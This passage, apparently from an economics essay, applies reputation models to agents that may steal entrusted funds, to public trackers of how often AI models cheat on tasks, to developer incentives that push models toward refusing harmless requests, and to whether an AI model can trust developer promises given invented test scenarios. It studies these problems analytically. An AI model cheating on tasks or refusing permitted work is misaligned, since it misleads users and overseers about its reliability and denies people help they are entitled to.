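Even a genuine record can fail to keep an agent honest, because the clients it attracts also give the agent more money to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose record has a score and a depth, which is the amount of evidence behind the score. Both attract business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money clients have entrusted to it and starts again under a new name.

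Suppose clients entrust an agent with $10,000 per period. It earns a 6% fee if it is honest and can steal 70% if it isn't. A new identity costs $500 and attracts only $100 of business per period. These figures are Gatta and colleagues' baseline, scaled to dollars. Let δ be 0.9 and, for simplicity, assume records change so slowly that business stays at its current level.

Honest work earns $600 per period, which is worth 600/(1 − 0.9) = $6,000 in total. Stealing brings in $7,000. Subtracting $500 for the new identity and adding $54 from honest work under the new name leaves $6,554, so the agent does better by stealing.

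The first two columns of results show how the choice depends on the size of the business. In the last two, the agent must post a deposit of 10% of the money it handles and loses the deposit if it steals. The agent forgoes a 3% return per period on the deposit while it is locked up.

| Clients' money per period | Honest, no deposit | Stealing, no deposit | Honest, with deposit | Stealing, with deposit |
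|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,654 | $1,710 | $1,351 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,054 | $2,850 | $2,551 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 | $5,700 | $5,551 |

Without a deposit, the agent stays honest until clients entrust it with more than about $4,460, and then steals. Clients who rely on its record would feel safest just when it starts stealing. With the deposit, the agent earns more by staying honest at every level in the table. The smallest deposit that keeps the agent honest at $10,000 is about 8%.

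A better record increases the temptation to steal whenever the share that the agent can steal is larger than f/(1 − δ), where f is the fee. Here the limit is 0.06/0.1, or 60%, and the agent can steal 70%. If δ were 0.95, the limit would be 120%, which is more than an agent can steal, so a better record would make the agent safer. Honest work at $10,000 would then be worth $12,000, far more than stealing would yield.

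The formula assumes that records barely change. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, the results closely matched the formula when records changed very slowly, but differed more as records changed faster. An agent whose business is still growing has more to lose than the table suggests.

Deposits also reduce honest agents' effort, because an agent that has to lock up money gains less from attracting business. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. They also find that theft is generally less attractive when a thief has to start again than when it can keep its identity and part of its record. A registry that lets old good ratings outweigh a recent theft makes theft more attractive.

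The model assumes that the agent weighs gains and losses correctly and that somebody notices the theft. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) designs penalties for markets where neither is certain. The platform sees only unreliable complaints, and the sellers are language models whose behavior depends on how their instructions are worded. A penalty that would deter a seller that weighs gains and losses correctly may have no effect on a language model. It may still influence the model's owner, who loses the deposit and can switch to a different model.

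### Public comparisons of conduct

Outside testers can give users a record that the developer did not write, for example by publishing a tracker that compares how often different models cheat on the same tasks. Such a tracker might show that one model cheats in 1% of runs, a second in 5% and a third in half.

If the second and third models came from the same developer, the developer's name would be a poor substitute for the particular model's record. A user would also struggle to detect the smaller differences through experience. If runs were independent, five clean runs would be more than 20 times as likely from the first model as from the third. Telling the first from the second with the same confidence would take 73 clean runs. A tracker can run that many tests, but its results apply to real work only if models behave there as they do in the test scenarios.

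Better outside information can reduce the incentive to build a reputation. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026), competitors in the chain store game regularly receive public news about the incumbent's type. The normal incumbent then gains less by fighting, because the news may reveal its type anyway, and it may fail to deter every early competitor even if it is very patient and the game is very long. Deterrence can still survive, even when the incumbent's reputation starts low. By analogy, a developer has less reason to make a careless model look careful if testers will soon find out. Users lose some good behavior that was only for show but get more accurate information about what they are buying.

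A tracker that counts only misconduct may also encourage developers to make their models refuse harmless requests. Suppose a developer earns 1 when its model answers a harmless chemistry question, but has a 1% chance of losing 500 in a scandal over the answer. The developer does better if the model refuses, just as the mechanic protects his record by doing needless tune-ups.

The comparison holds only in part. The mechanic's customers can't tell a needless tune-up from a necessary one, but a user can often see that a refusal was unnecessary and switch to another model. Most requests are also clearly acceptable, so a model can show it is useful without risking its record. We should therefore expect too many refusals on sensitive subjects, rather than the complete collapse of trade in Ely and Välimäki's example. The risk of needless refusals is greatest where the people who punish a bad answer,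 such as regulators and journalists, lose nothing from a refusal. Testers could reduce it by counting needless refusals as well as misconduct.

### Promises made to an AI

A developer may also want an AI model to believe a promise, for example that it will not be penalised for reporting its own faults. The theory favors the developer in one respect, because a developer that could make such promises to many models in turn has a long-term reputation to protect. But in Fudenberg and colleagues' model of honesty, the other side knows whether the player kept its earlier promises, and an AI model usually can't check this. It often has no memory of earlier conversations, and the developer controls much of what it reads in training and in use. If an honest developer and a dishonest one could show the AI model the same record, that record gives it no reason to trust either.

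Developers also test models with invented situations, so a model has some reason to doubt that a particular offer is real. A developer could make its promises more believable by publishing them and letting outsiders record whether it kept them, since later models may learn about that record from sources the developer didn't write. The developer would also have to leave such promises out of its invented tests, or honour them there too.
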